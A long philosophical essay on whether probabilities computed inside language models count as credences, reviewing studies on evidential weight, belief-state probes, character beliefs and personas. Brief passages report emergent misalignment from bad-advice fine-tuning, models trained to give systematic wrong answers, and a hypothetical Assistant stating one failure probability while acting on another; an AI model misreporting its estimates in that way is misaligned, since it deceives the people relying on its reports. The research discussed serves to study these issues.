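Without such a report they are hard to separate, even for an agent who doesn't know the chance. In Lewis's last question, you give a credence of 0.27 to the chance of heads being 50 percent, 0.22 to its being 35 percent, and 0.51 to its being 80 percent. Your credence in heads should then be

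0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

You are certain that the chance isn't 0.62, so your credence differs from the chance. But 0.62 is also the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is, which makes it a natural estimate of the chance. A researcher who found 0.62 in a network couldn't tell from the number whether it was a credence in heads or an estimate of the physical chance of heads.

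More information tends to bring credence and chance closer together. On Lewis's account, the chance of an event is the credence any reasonable initial credence function gives it, conditional on the whole history of the world so far and the full truth about how chances depend on history. In the earlier table, the network's credence that the pump would fail was 0.70 and the chance was 0.60. A rational network could have that credence if it didn't know about a crack in the metal, or if it knew something about how the week would end. If it knew the chance and had no inadmissible information, such as how the week would end, its credence would also be 0.60.

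A rational agent may follow quantities other than chance in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's principle as one of several rules for deferring to an expert. If you regard the local forecaster as an expert and she gives rain a probability of 0.1, your credence in rain may well become 0.1 too. Some philosophers have proposed a similar rule for relative frequencies. A network's number can therefore match a chance, a frequency or a trusted author's opinion and still be a credence. But we would expect the same match from a rational agent that deferred to the source and from a system that only stored the source's number.

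### What if there are no chances?

Bruno de Finetti would have rejected the choice between a chance and a credence. He wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that no probabilities exist outside our heads, and he compared belief in such probabilities to belief in phlogiston and witches. In *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) defends the part of this view that matters most for forecasting. He imagines a program that outputs 1 or 0, either by computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi or by using random noise. Someone who doesn't know the output is uncertain in both cases, and a probability can describe that uncertainty whatever its cause.

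De Finetti could also explain why people find it useful to talk about unknown chances. Suppose an agent considers a series of tosses exchangeable, meaning she finds any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads equally probable. De Finetti's representation theorem shows that if the series could continue forever and she would still consider it exchangeable, her credences are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed chance of heads but is unsure what it is. She can use "the unknown chance" in calculations to summarize her opinions about sequences, without believing that the coin has such a property.

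Höltgen's historical example is roulette, where the usual odds look like objective chances but depend on leaving out information about the motion of the wheel and ball. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcome better than those odds do, and they used it successfully in casinos.

De Finetti's view that there are no objective chances is attractive, and an agent could make every forecast and decision without deciding whether it is true. If it is true, a network's number can't be an objective chance, but it still need not be the network's own credence. If a network has learned an engineer's formula for wear and computes 0.2 for a pump, de Finetti could say that 0.2 expresses the engineer's opinion. A network could also still track the share of past pump-weeks that ended in a failure, because that share is only a count. And because de Finetti defined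 probabilities by an individual's bets, anyone applying his definition to a network would first need to identify the individual.

### Two tosses of a coin

A single probability can't show whether an agent knows the chance, but a pair of predictions can. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair and thinks another coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The agent's credence in heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both coins, because the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5.

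The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5² = 0.25 for the fair coin. For the other coin, it is 0.2² = 0.04 on one hypothesis and 0.8² = 0.64 on the other, which average to 0.34. Dividing by the probability of heads on the first toss gives the probability of heads after heads:

| | First toss heads | Both tosses heads | Heads after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
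| Chance of 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The first toss is evidence about whether the coin's chance of heads is 0.8 or 0.2. After one head, the agent's credence that the chance is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so its credence that the next toss lands heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent knows the coin is fair, its credence of 0.5 in heads is resilient in Lewis's sense, so one more toss doesn't change it.

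If we already know that a network's numbers are its credences, a rise from 0.50 to 0.68 shows that the network is uncertain about the chance. The rise alone doesn't show whose uncertainty it is, or even that anyone is uncertain. Suppose a machine picks one of the two coins at random and tosses it twice, and does this 1,000 times. On average, the first toss will land heads 500 times, and the second will also land heads in 340 of those. A table of the results would then give a frequency of heads after heads of 0.68. Before the machine picks a coin, the chance of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is also 0.68. So is the simulated credence, after one heads, of a gambler who doesn't know which coin she has.

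A number that stays at 0.50 is no easier to interpret, because a program that ignored the first toss would return 0.50 as well.

### Training a network on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) used the same comparison in *Experts Don't Cheat* to measure what a model doesn't know. They trained it on questions that each had two independent answers, and let it see one answer while it predicted the other. A larger improvement in its prediction indicates that it had more left to learn, just as looking at a neighbour's exam paper can help a student who doesn't know the answer but not an expert.

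For the coins, the measure is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of one. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for the other. The 0.09 is also the variance of the possible chances, since 0.2 and 0.8 each lie 0.3 from their average and 0.3² = 0.09. Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the measure equals the variance of the true probabilities among the cases that the model does not distinguish. Calibration on pairs means, for example, that pairs to which the model gives a probability of 0.34 occur 34 percent of the time. If such a model gives heads 50 percent for a large group of coins and the variance is at most 0.0005, at least 95 percent of those coins have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

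The method worked well on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each of ten labels. Some photographs are ambiguous, so splitting a prediction between "cat" and "dog" may be correct. The best pair-trained model had an estimated average squared error of 0.054 and an actual error of 0.052. For a group of eight ordinary networks, the differences between their predictions gave an estimated error of 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053.

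In another experiment, a small language model answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with true statements chosen at random. The model may give "That is the number 6" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because it could equally have said that the digit is even. Comparing the answer's probability before and after showing the model that answer helps distinguish these cases. A filter based on this comparison accepted more answers, with a lower share of false ones, than filters based on the answer's probability alone or on how many sampled answers agreed.

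Johnson and colleagues describe the results in terms of what a model "knows", but they define this fairly narrowly, by which cases the model treats alike and how much the true probabilities vary among them. In the photograph experiment, the "true probabilities" are shares of people, and training rewards the model for matching the frequencies of pairs of labels. The method can reliably detect that a model's 0.5 covers a mixture of different cases. Calling this the model's uncertainty about a chance requires already having a reason to treat the 0.5 as its credence.

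### How many observations is a probability worth?

A longer series of tosses reveals more than a pair does. If an agent starts out considering every possible chance of heads equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, her credence in heads on the next toss should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). After one head in two tosses, it is 0.5, and another head raises it to 3/5, or 0.60. After twenty heads in forty tosses, it is also 0.5, but another head raises it only to 22/43, or 0.51. The two credences of 0.5 differ in evidential weight, the amount of evidence that supports a probability.

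Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this weight in nine language models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, which means that anyone can download them. The researchers gave the models information about a coin by four kinds of text:

- a record of every toss, such as "H T H H";
- a summary with the numbers of heads and tails;
- a report of the chance from a source that had been right 95 or 55 percent of the time;
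- an instruction to assume a certain chance.

They also changed the activations of some models directly. In steering, they computed the average difference between a model's activations on records with 75 percent heads and on records with 25 percent heads, then added this difference to the activations on another record. In transplanting, they copied the activations from the end of a long record to the end of a short one.

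They then read each model's probability of heads in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to H as the next symbol. The estimate is the model's answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. Finally, they added new tosses, usually sixteen, and measured how much each number changed.

Let π be the share of heads in the original information, m the number of new tosses and κ the share of heads among them. Li and colleagues fitted the model's new probability to the formula

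p = c + aπ + Sκ,

where c is a constant, a measures how much of the old information still counts, and S measures the effect of the new tosses. The weight of the old information, in tosses, is then

w = m a/S.

For the ideal agent above, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is about 0.78 and S is about 0.195. The old information counts four times as much as the new, so w = 16 × 4 = 64. A record and a summary of the same 64 tosses should both give w = 64.

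In the nine models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The wording of the question also mattered, as results for four of the larger models show:

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
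| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The differences remained when Li and colleagues compared only records and summaries that had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other. In five of the six models they ran on their own machines, the same sixteen tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate from the summary moved further in four of these models, and the estimate from the record moved further in the fifth. The layout of the text also had an effect. In the three models where the researchers could measure it, the continuation hardly changed in response to the new tosses when they were added to the same line as the old record instead of starting a new line.

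### What the models do when told the chance

The Principal Principle applies most directly to the models that read a statement of the chance. If an agent is certain of the chance, no number of further tosses should change its credence, so the credence should have infinite weight. No model revised a probability it had received as an instruction when the question was about the next 100 tosses. Lewis called this pattern resilient, but a system can produce it by following the instruction, without believing anything about the coin. The strongest version of the instruction told the model to use the stated value "regardless of any observations". Four of the models revised the number when the question was about the next toss.

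An ideal agent would discount a source's report according to the source's reliability, then drop the report if the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B left its estimate unchanged after sixteen tosses. The other five models that the researchers ran themselves gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses.

A report of the coin's chance of heads could have almost no effect on a model's probability for the next symbol. When the reported chance rose by 10 percentage points, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for H as the next symbol rose by only about 0.1 points. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by 10 points, that probability rose by about 7 points. If it were the model's credence in heads, and the model trusted the source, the weak response to the report would violate the Principal Principle. The probability makes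 more sense as a prediction of how a string of letters will continue. The model's estimate followed the report and barely changed with the record, so in this model neither number combined all the information about the coin in the text. In the larger models, the two numbers were closer together.

Earlier coin experiments found a similar split. According to Li and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that tosses in the prompt affected models' next-token probabilities more than a stated bias did, and that every model gave older tosses less weight than recent ones. Li and colleagues repeated part of that work with 100 flips in which the rate of heads changed halfway through, and three models mostly followed the last 50. An agent who considered the tosses exchangeable would weight them all equally, but one who suspected that the coin had changed would also favour recent tosses. In the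 100-flip test, that suspicion would have been correct.

### Answers without evidence behind them

Steering changed the networks' answers without giving them as much weight as real tosses would have. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, adding the steering direction at the end of a record shifted the continuation as a real difference in the tosses would have. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of the shift remained in Llama and 24 percent in Qwen, compared with 42 and 43 percent of the difference between real records. The shift survived a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new tosses caused the decline.

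The steered answer lasted in Qwen3.8-27B. When Li and colleagues steered the model at sixteen positions, 40 percent of the shift remained after sixteen tosses, while 29 percent of the difference remained with real records. Three quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text. This might explain the result, but they had only one such model, so they couldn't separate the effect of these layers from that of its other differences.

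They also tried to add weight directly, using the average difference between activations on 64-toss and 8-toss records. Short records were then worth 3 to 5 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 17 for long ones. Copying the final activations of a long record didn't transfer its weight either.

Li and colleagues propose that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recompute its weight from whatever text they can look back at. When they blocked Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses, the record lost about 70 percent of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 while it could still see the first 48. When three of the larger models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The answers followed the written counts even when the counts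 were wrong.

Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. The researchers could see only these models' replies, so they don't know whether the weight came from hidden reasoning. All the experiments concerned coins, and the weights may differ for beliefs a model acquired in training.

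Weight is informative about credence, because a researcher who looked only at the current number would treat a steered 0.55 and a well-supported 0.55 as the same opinion. But something can give evidence the ideal weight without holding a credence. A spreadsheet that computes (k + 1)/(n + 2) does this for every record and summary. The wrong weight doesn't rule out a credence either, since people's confidence also depends too little on the amount of evidence, as Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992. The varying weights are more of a problem for the phrase "the network's credence in heads", because it is unclear which answer the phrase refers to if the same 64 tosses get a weight of 9 under one question and 25 under another.

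### Posteriors inside the network

Research on activations has found something that looks more like a single underlying opinion. It uses hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities that the symbols so far give to the hidden states, also called the posterior. After each symbol x, the belief in state j becomes

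new belief in j = Σᵢ (belief in i) × P(emit x and move to j | i) / P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the observer had given to x.

The earlier coins make a simple example, with three hidden states that never change: the coin is fair, its chance of heads is 0.2, or its chance of heads is 0.8. An observer who is sure the coin is fair has the belief state (1, 0, 0), and one who is sure it is biased but finds both biases equally likely has (0, 0.5, 0.5). Both give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. After a head, (1, 0, 0) stays the same and (0, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.2, 0.8). A belief state can therefore contain information that the next-token distribution leaves out.

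If each belief state is a point in space, the points an observer can reach form a definite shape, which is sometimes a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small networks to predict the symbols from such processes, without giving them the hidden states. They found the expected fractal in a flat, two-dimensional slice of the activations.

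Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar shapes in six ordinary language models that had not been trained on these processes. They gave each model 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Once the model's predictions had stopped improving, they trained linear probes to read the belief state from its activations. At the best layer, the probes accounted for 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the belief states. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the activations, the probes failed.

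A probe might succeed only because belief states are easy to work out from the next-token probabilities. This explanation can't be ruled out for the Mess3 family of processes, because the belief state and the next-token distribution determine each other. But for two families that Balcells and colleagues designed, the activations predicted the belief state better than even the true next-token probabilities did. Part of the probes' success still came from other structure in the activations, since the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns.

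The models seem to use this information. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the later layers at the last ten letters with a different one, the model's next prediction moved to what the new belief state implied. A randomly chosen belief state didn't have that effect. However, a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the result. Whether the extra information affects later predictions is unresolved.

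### A credence or a useful statistic?

There is a good case for calling these posteriors credences, because people use credences in much the same way. The posteriors concern something the model can't observe directly, change with the evidence roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and affect the model's outputs. The term "belief state" also makes them sound like credences, though here it is only a technical term for the posterior.

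The case against counting the posteriors as credences starts from the fact that they are useful for prediction whether or not the system believes anything. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the question at hand. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic for a coin's bias. The belief state is one for predicting a hidden Markov model, because two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for everything that follows. A program of a few lines can apply the update formula above exactly, and its numbers will be coherent and respond perfectly to evidence. If that program has credences about hidden states, then having a credence requires very little.

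It is also unclear what these posteriors represent in the model. The researchers chose the hidden states and know what they stand for, but the model received only letters. De Finetti's theorem lets us describe every prediction about the coin as an opinion about sequences of tosses, without a hidden chance. Similarly, a number that a researcher reads as "0.8 that the coin favours heads" might represent only which letters are likely to follow.

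Li and colleagues copied activations from the end of one record to another. If those activations held a complete belief state about the coin, the copy should have carried over the prediction and its weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, copying the last four positions moved the prediction at most 14 percent of the way toward the first record's and left the weight unchanged. This doesn't contradict Balcells and colleagues, who studied different processes and models and changed activations to influence the very next prediction. But it suggests that even when a probe can find a posterior at some point in the text, the model mostly goes back to the text instead of using that posterior when more evidence arrives.

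## Whose degrees of belief does a network compute when it predicts text?

Ordinary text, like the letters from a hidden Markov model, depends on hidden states, which include the beliefs of the people who wrote it. A network can therefore predict maintenance reports better if it computes how confident their writers are that a pump will fail, whatever it computes about the pump itself.

### A number that no author holds

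Suppose two kinds of author write about our pump. Seventy percent of them have a credence of 0.9 in F, the claim that the pump fails this week, and the rest have a credence of 0.2. When asked whether the pump will fail, each author writes "yes" if their credence is above one half and "no" if it is below. A network that can't tell the authors apart does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.70, at an average loss of 0.61. But the earlier text contains clues to the kind of author, such as a complaint about hot oil or praise for a recent repair. A network that uses these clues to identify the kind of author can predict every answer and bring its loss close to zero. Training rewards this inference whether or not the authors are right about the pump.

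In general, the best prediction is a weighted sum over kinds of author:

P(next words | text) = Σₖ P(author is of kind k | text) × P(next words | kind k, text).

The weights change as the text reveals more about who is writing. A real network doesn't have to contain a list of authors, and it may only approximate this sum.

We can average the authors' credences in F with the same weights:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

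The average for not-F is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The two averages add up to 1, as averages of coherent credences must, even though no author has a credence of 0.69 in F.

The average is easy to confuse with the share of authors who would answer "yes", which is 0.70. If the more confident authors had a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average would fall to 0.48 and the share would still be 0.70. The shares can also be incoherent when the averages are coherent. If every author had a credence of 0.4 that the pump will fail with an alarm and 0.3 that it will fail without one, they would all answer "yes" to "Will it fail?" but "no" to each of the two ways it could fail. The shares would be 1, 0 and 0, which violates the axioms even though every author is coherent.

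The network may have no use for 0.69. To predict a yes or a no, it needs 0.70. If the authors state percentages, it should give "90" a probability of 0.70, "20" a probability of 0.30, and "69" almost nothing. A linear probe could still output 0.69. If the activations contain the weight w on the more confident authors, the probe can compute the average credence as 0.2 + 0.7w. Researchers would then have a coherent number that responds sensibly to the text, even though no author has that degree of belief and the network never computes it.

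The network might also have a separate estimate of F, say 0.35, based on the vibration log. This estimate also helps it predict text, since a competent engineer who reads the same log will probably reach a similar figure. So text prediction can reward a network for tracking both what authors think and what is true, and the two estimates may differ considerably.

If the authors reason badly, a faithful simulation has to reproduce their mistakes. Suppose the more confident authors have a credence of 0.9 in F and 0.3 in not-F, while the others are coherent at 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are then 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 1.14. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the others instead have a credence of 0.2 in F and one third in not-F, the averages are 0.69 and 0.31 again, which are coherent although neither group's credences are.

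### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

Burns expected networks to contain only a few features that resemble truth. Several experiments have since looked for at least two such features in the same network, one for what is true and another for what somebody thinks is true.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories such as the following. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded activations from the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

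For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true. The first probe worked on many heads. The second did no better than chance on most heads, but reached over 80 percent accuracy on a group in the middle layers.

The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction associated with statements the character believes but that are false in the story. When the model had to choose which of two beliefs a character held, its accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent for characters who had missed the crucial event and fell from 95 to 85 percent for those who had seen it. A shift in a random direction had almost no effect, so the model seems to use the information the probes found.

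Zhu and colleagues generously describe what is true in the story as the model's own belief, but the model need not believe that Noor or her pitcher exists. A reader of a novel also keeps track of what has happened and what each character knows without believing any of it. The experiment shows that a network can separate a fact of the story from a character's opinion about it, but both might be part of the simulation.

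### Alice, Bob and the right answer

A model's output can also follow a character's mistakes while its activations still contain the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the arithmetic questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

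The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to identify the correct answers, even though the model was giving Bob's. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method scored a true answer above a false one 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 87 percent for one trained on the correct answers on Alice's prompts.

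Contrast-consistent search did less well, closing 54 percent of the gap between those two reference probes when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15 percent when trained on all the prompts together.

These results don't establish that the probes found the model's own opinion. The correct answers were also Alice's answers, and the models had learned both characters' answers in the same training. In the arithmetic task, a model must work out the real sum before it can apply Bob's rule, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find that sum. Several sets of prompts also asked what the named character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks a certain city is the capital. An answer that is wrong about the city may therefore be correct about what Bob thinks.

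### Does a model that plays Darwin believe in the aether?

Newer experiments compare deeper and shallower ways of giving a model a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studied 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each one, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black collected false claims the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected false claims the character would have rejected on the same topics. They rescaled a truth probe's output so that false test statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

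When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice, it adopted the character convincingly, giving the character's identity 98 percent of the time. But the probe's average for the false claims the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When the researchers had the model assert one of these claims and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained the claim only 14 percent of the time. It maintained true claims that the character would have accepted 65 percent of the time, so it wasn't retracting every claim that was challenged. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

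Open Character Training, a deeper form of training, had more effect. In this method, another model writes replies that follow a short description of the character's outlook. The trained model learns to prefer these replies to its own, then learns from the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting models defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time. In the later layer that the researchers mainly used, the probe's output rose by 0.20 more for these beliefs than for false claims the character would have rejected. The models also became more likely to deny modern facts.

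The largest change came from training that wasn't meant to create a historical character. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the Llama model, this fine-tuning raised the probe's output by 0.28 for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who had committed them. When asked about false claims on a range of topics, the model defended 56 percent of them and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time.

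A probe output of 0.43 places a claim a little under halfway between the average false statement and the average true one. This isn't a degree of belief, because the model might be fairly sure that the claim is false and still represent it as sounding plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. However, the probe's output did help predict whether the model would defend a claim. The model defended about 7 percent of claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. This relationship is weak, but it connects the activations to something besides the words of the original answer.

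Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes during role-play. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probe from merely tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, they included prompts that said it was "opposite day" and every answer should be reversed.

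They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, and another in which it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, the probe began to score incorrect answers higher than correct ones, while its results for basic science stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the probe's results switched back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect.

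Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its beliefs had not changed. The argument between the two chatbots supports this view, because a sincere believer would be unlikely to change sides every turn. But it also means that a probe can follow the current role even when researchers have designed the probe to ignore simple reversals.

This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of playing Darwin. The two teams used different models, questions and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results whether a claim appeared in the user's turn or the model's, so its position probably doesn't explain the difference. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models represent truth along several directions, some general and others specific to a subject. If that is right, one probe's output could change with the role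 while another's barely changed. None of these experiments used authors with intermediate credences, so they don't show whether a network would represent 0.9, 0.2 and its own estimate of the pump's condition at the same time.

### Who would the believer be?

If one of these numbers is a belief, it is unclear whose belief it is. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. On their account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation, rather than committing to one in advance, and narrows it as the conversation proceeds. This is the weighted sum from the pump example, with characters in place of authors. It is then useful to describe a character as having beliefs, but we needn't conclude anything about the model from that description.

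Other philosophers have looked for an entity that could have the beliefs. One candidate is the model, meaning the network with its fixed weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts three objections that David Chalmers raised to this candidate in 2025: a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations for one set of beliefs to explain.

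The second objection doesn't rule out credences, because a fixed model could have fixed conditional credences, such as 0.8 in F given hot oil, and each conversation would only supply the condition. The third is harder to answer. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its actions well enough, and they agree that a whole model fails this test. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that questions about what a system represents are primarily about the language model, while questions about its dispositions to act are primarily about the chatbot built on it. A credence seems to involve both representation and dispositions to act.

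In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours attributing "quasi-beliefs" to an entity that lasts for one conversation. The term leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. On his view, the entity can survive if the provider switches models partway through, because the new model takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin would instead count two successive minds, if there are minds here at all, because the new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to process the transcript to compute its own.

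Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts even that long. He argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the computation to the next too weakly. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads carry much more than the transcript does. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found activity for "rabbit" before the model had written the line's first word. That activity influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

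Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, by which they mean stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. On one view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active. On the other, it is the machinery in the model that produces a persona wherever it appears, so the same mind can be present in thousands of conversations. They consider both serious alternatives to the view that each conversation has one mind, and don't choose among the three.

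They also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious, then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked "who are you?" ten times before the edit and ten times after, it answered "ghost in the machine" every time before and called itself a language model every time after. The persona therefore depends partly on activations from earlier in the conversation, though this is a preliminary result from one model.

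This dispute affects what a coherence test measures, because the axioms apply to the credences of a single believer. Suppose one user tells a chatbot that a mechanic has just replaced the pump's bearings, and another tells it that the oil smells hot. The network computes 0.1 for F in the first conversation and 0.8 in the second.

If each conversation has its own believer, these are two believers' opinions, based on different evidence. If the believer is the model, they could be its conditional credences, which are coherent. If the believer is a persona that exists in both conversations at once, a single mind has two different credences in F. Beckmann and Butlin find this less strange than it sounds, since a person's experiences can also lead them to hold different opinions at different times. The persona's branches would differ in the same way, except that they exist simultaneously.

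Andrews and Sarkar's betting test raises the same problem, because each of the 14 probabilities came from a separate session. If each session had its own believer, 14 believers gave one number each. A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from people who disagree, even if each is coherent. The sessions shared the same weights and data, so their disagreement is still a defect in a forecasting tool, but it is a defect in one mind only if the same believer was present in every session. Smolin and Wilder found that the believer's opinion can change even within one conversation, when a model reasons before answering.

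### Are a stable persona's credences the system's own?

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns a distribution over personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. This suggests a simple answer to the problem of simulated credences. If nearly all the weight is on one persona, the weighted sum for F is essentially that persona's credence in F. Since the persona produces everything the chatbot says, we may as well call that credence the system's own.

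This view is appealing because it removes the oddity of a credence that no author holds. It would also be unfair to reject the Assistant's credences merely because training produced them, since people's opinions depend on their upbringing.

Training can also spread a persona's outlook well beyond the examples. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions that express one core belief, such as being worthless. The models then chose answers that fit this belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. But the study measured only answers, so it doesn't show how far the belief had changed what the models represented as true.

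The Darwin experiments are a problem for the reply. After fine-tuning, the model played its character consistently, but it rarely defended the character's false beliefs, and the truth probe's readings hardly changed. A persona can therefore speak consistently while the network retains a different estimate. For the ordinary Assistant, what the persona says and what the network estimates will usually agree, because developers mostly train it to give correct answers. This agreement makes the Assistant's credences look like the system's own, but it also makes it difficult to test whether they are.

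Stability is also a matter of degree. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a consistent character by how little its measured traits vary over a set of inputs. They found that truthfulness can stay steady during a conversation in some settings but reflect the model's earlier behavior in others. Beckmann and Butlin describe conversations that slowly move a model away from the Assistant without any explicit instruction to change. Even a small weight on other characters shifts the average credence. With a weight of 0.95 on an Assistant whose credence in F is 0.30 and 0.05 on authors whose credence is 0.90, the average is 0.33.

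Even a weight of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the credence is the network's own, because Shanahan's performer could play the same part for life and still be playing a part. This objection has some force if the network has and uses another estimate of F. For example, the Assistant might tell a manager that the pump has a 30 percent chance of failing, while the same network orders spare parts as if the chance were 60 percent. But if the network used 0.30 to answer the manager, order parts and plan the week's repairs, and had no other estimate, it would be much harder to deny that 0.30 was the system's own credence.

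## What would make one of these numbers the system's own degree of belief?

A number looks like a network's credence if the network uses it to answer a manager, order parts and plan repairs. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey held that how strongly someone believes a proposition is roughly how far they are prepared to act on it. This is a functional-role account, which identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On another account, interpretationism, a system's credences are whatever makes best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Defenders of either account need to explain why 0.70 might be the network's credence in F, the proposition that the pump fails this week, when its estimates of frequencies, base rates, chances and authors' opinions are not.

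### Acting on a number

An action reflects an agent's values as well as its credences. Suppose an agent pays $3,000 to repair the pump now. It might have a credence of 0.70 in F and expect a failure to cost $5,000, or a credence of 0.50 and expect a cost of $7,000. The expected loss is $3,500 either way, so the repair doesn't reveal the credence.

Ramsey found a way to separate the two. Start with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If the agent is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes on heads and getting it on tails, its credence in heads is one half. Now give the worst prize on offer a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. A prize that the agent likes exactly as much as a coin toss between those two is worth 0.5, and further tosses identify prizes worth 0.25, 0.75 and so on. Finally, offer the agent a choice between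 a certain prize and a gamble that pays the best prize if the pump fails and the worst if it doesn't. For an agent with a credence of b in F, the gamble is worth

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 0 = b.

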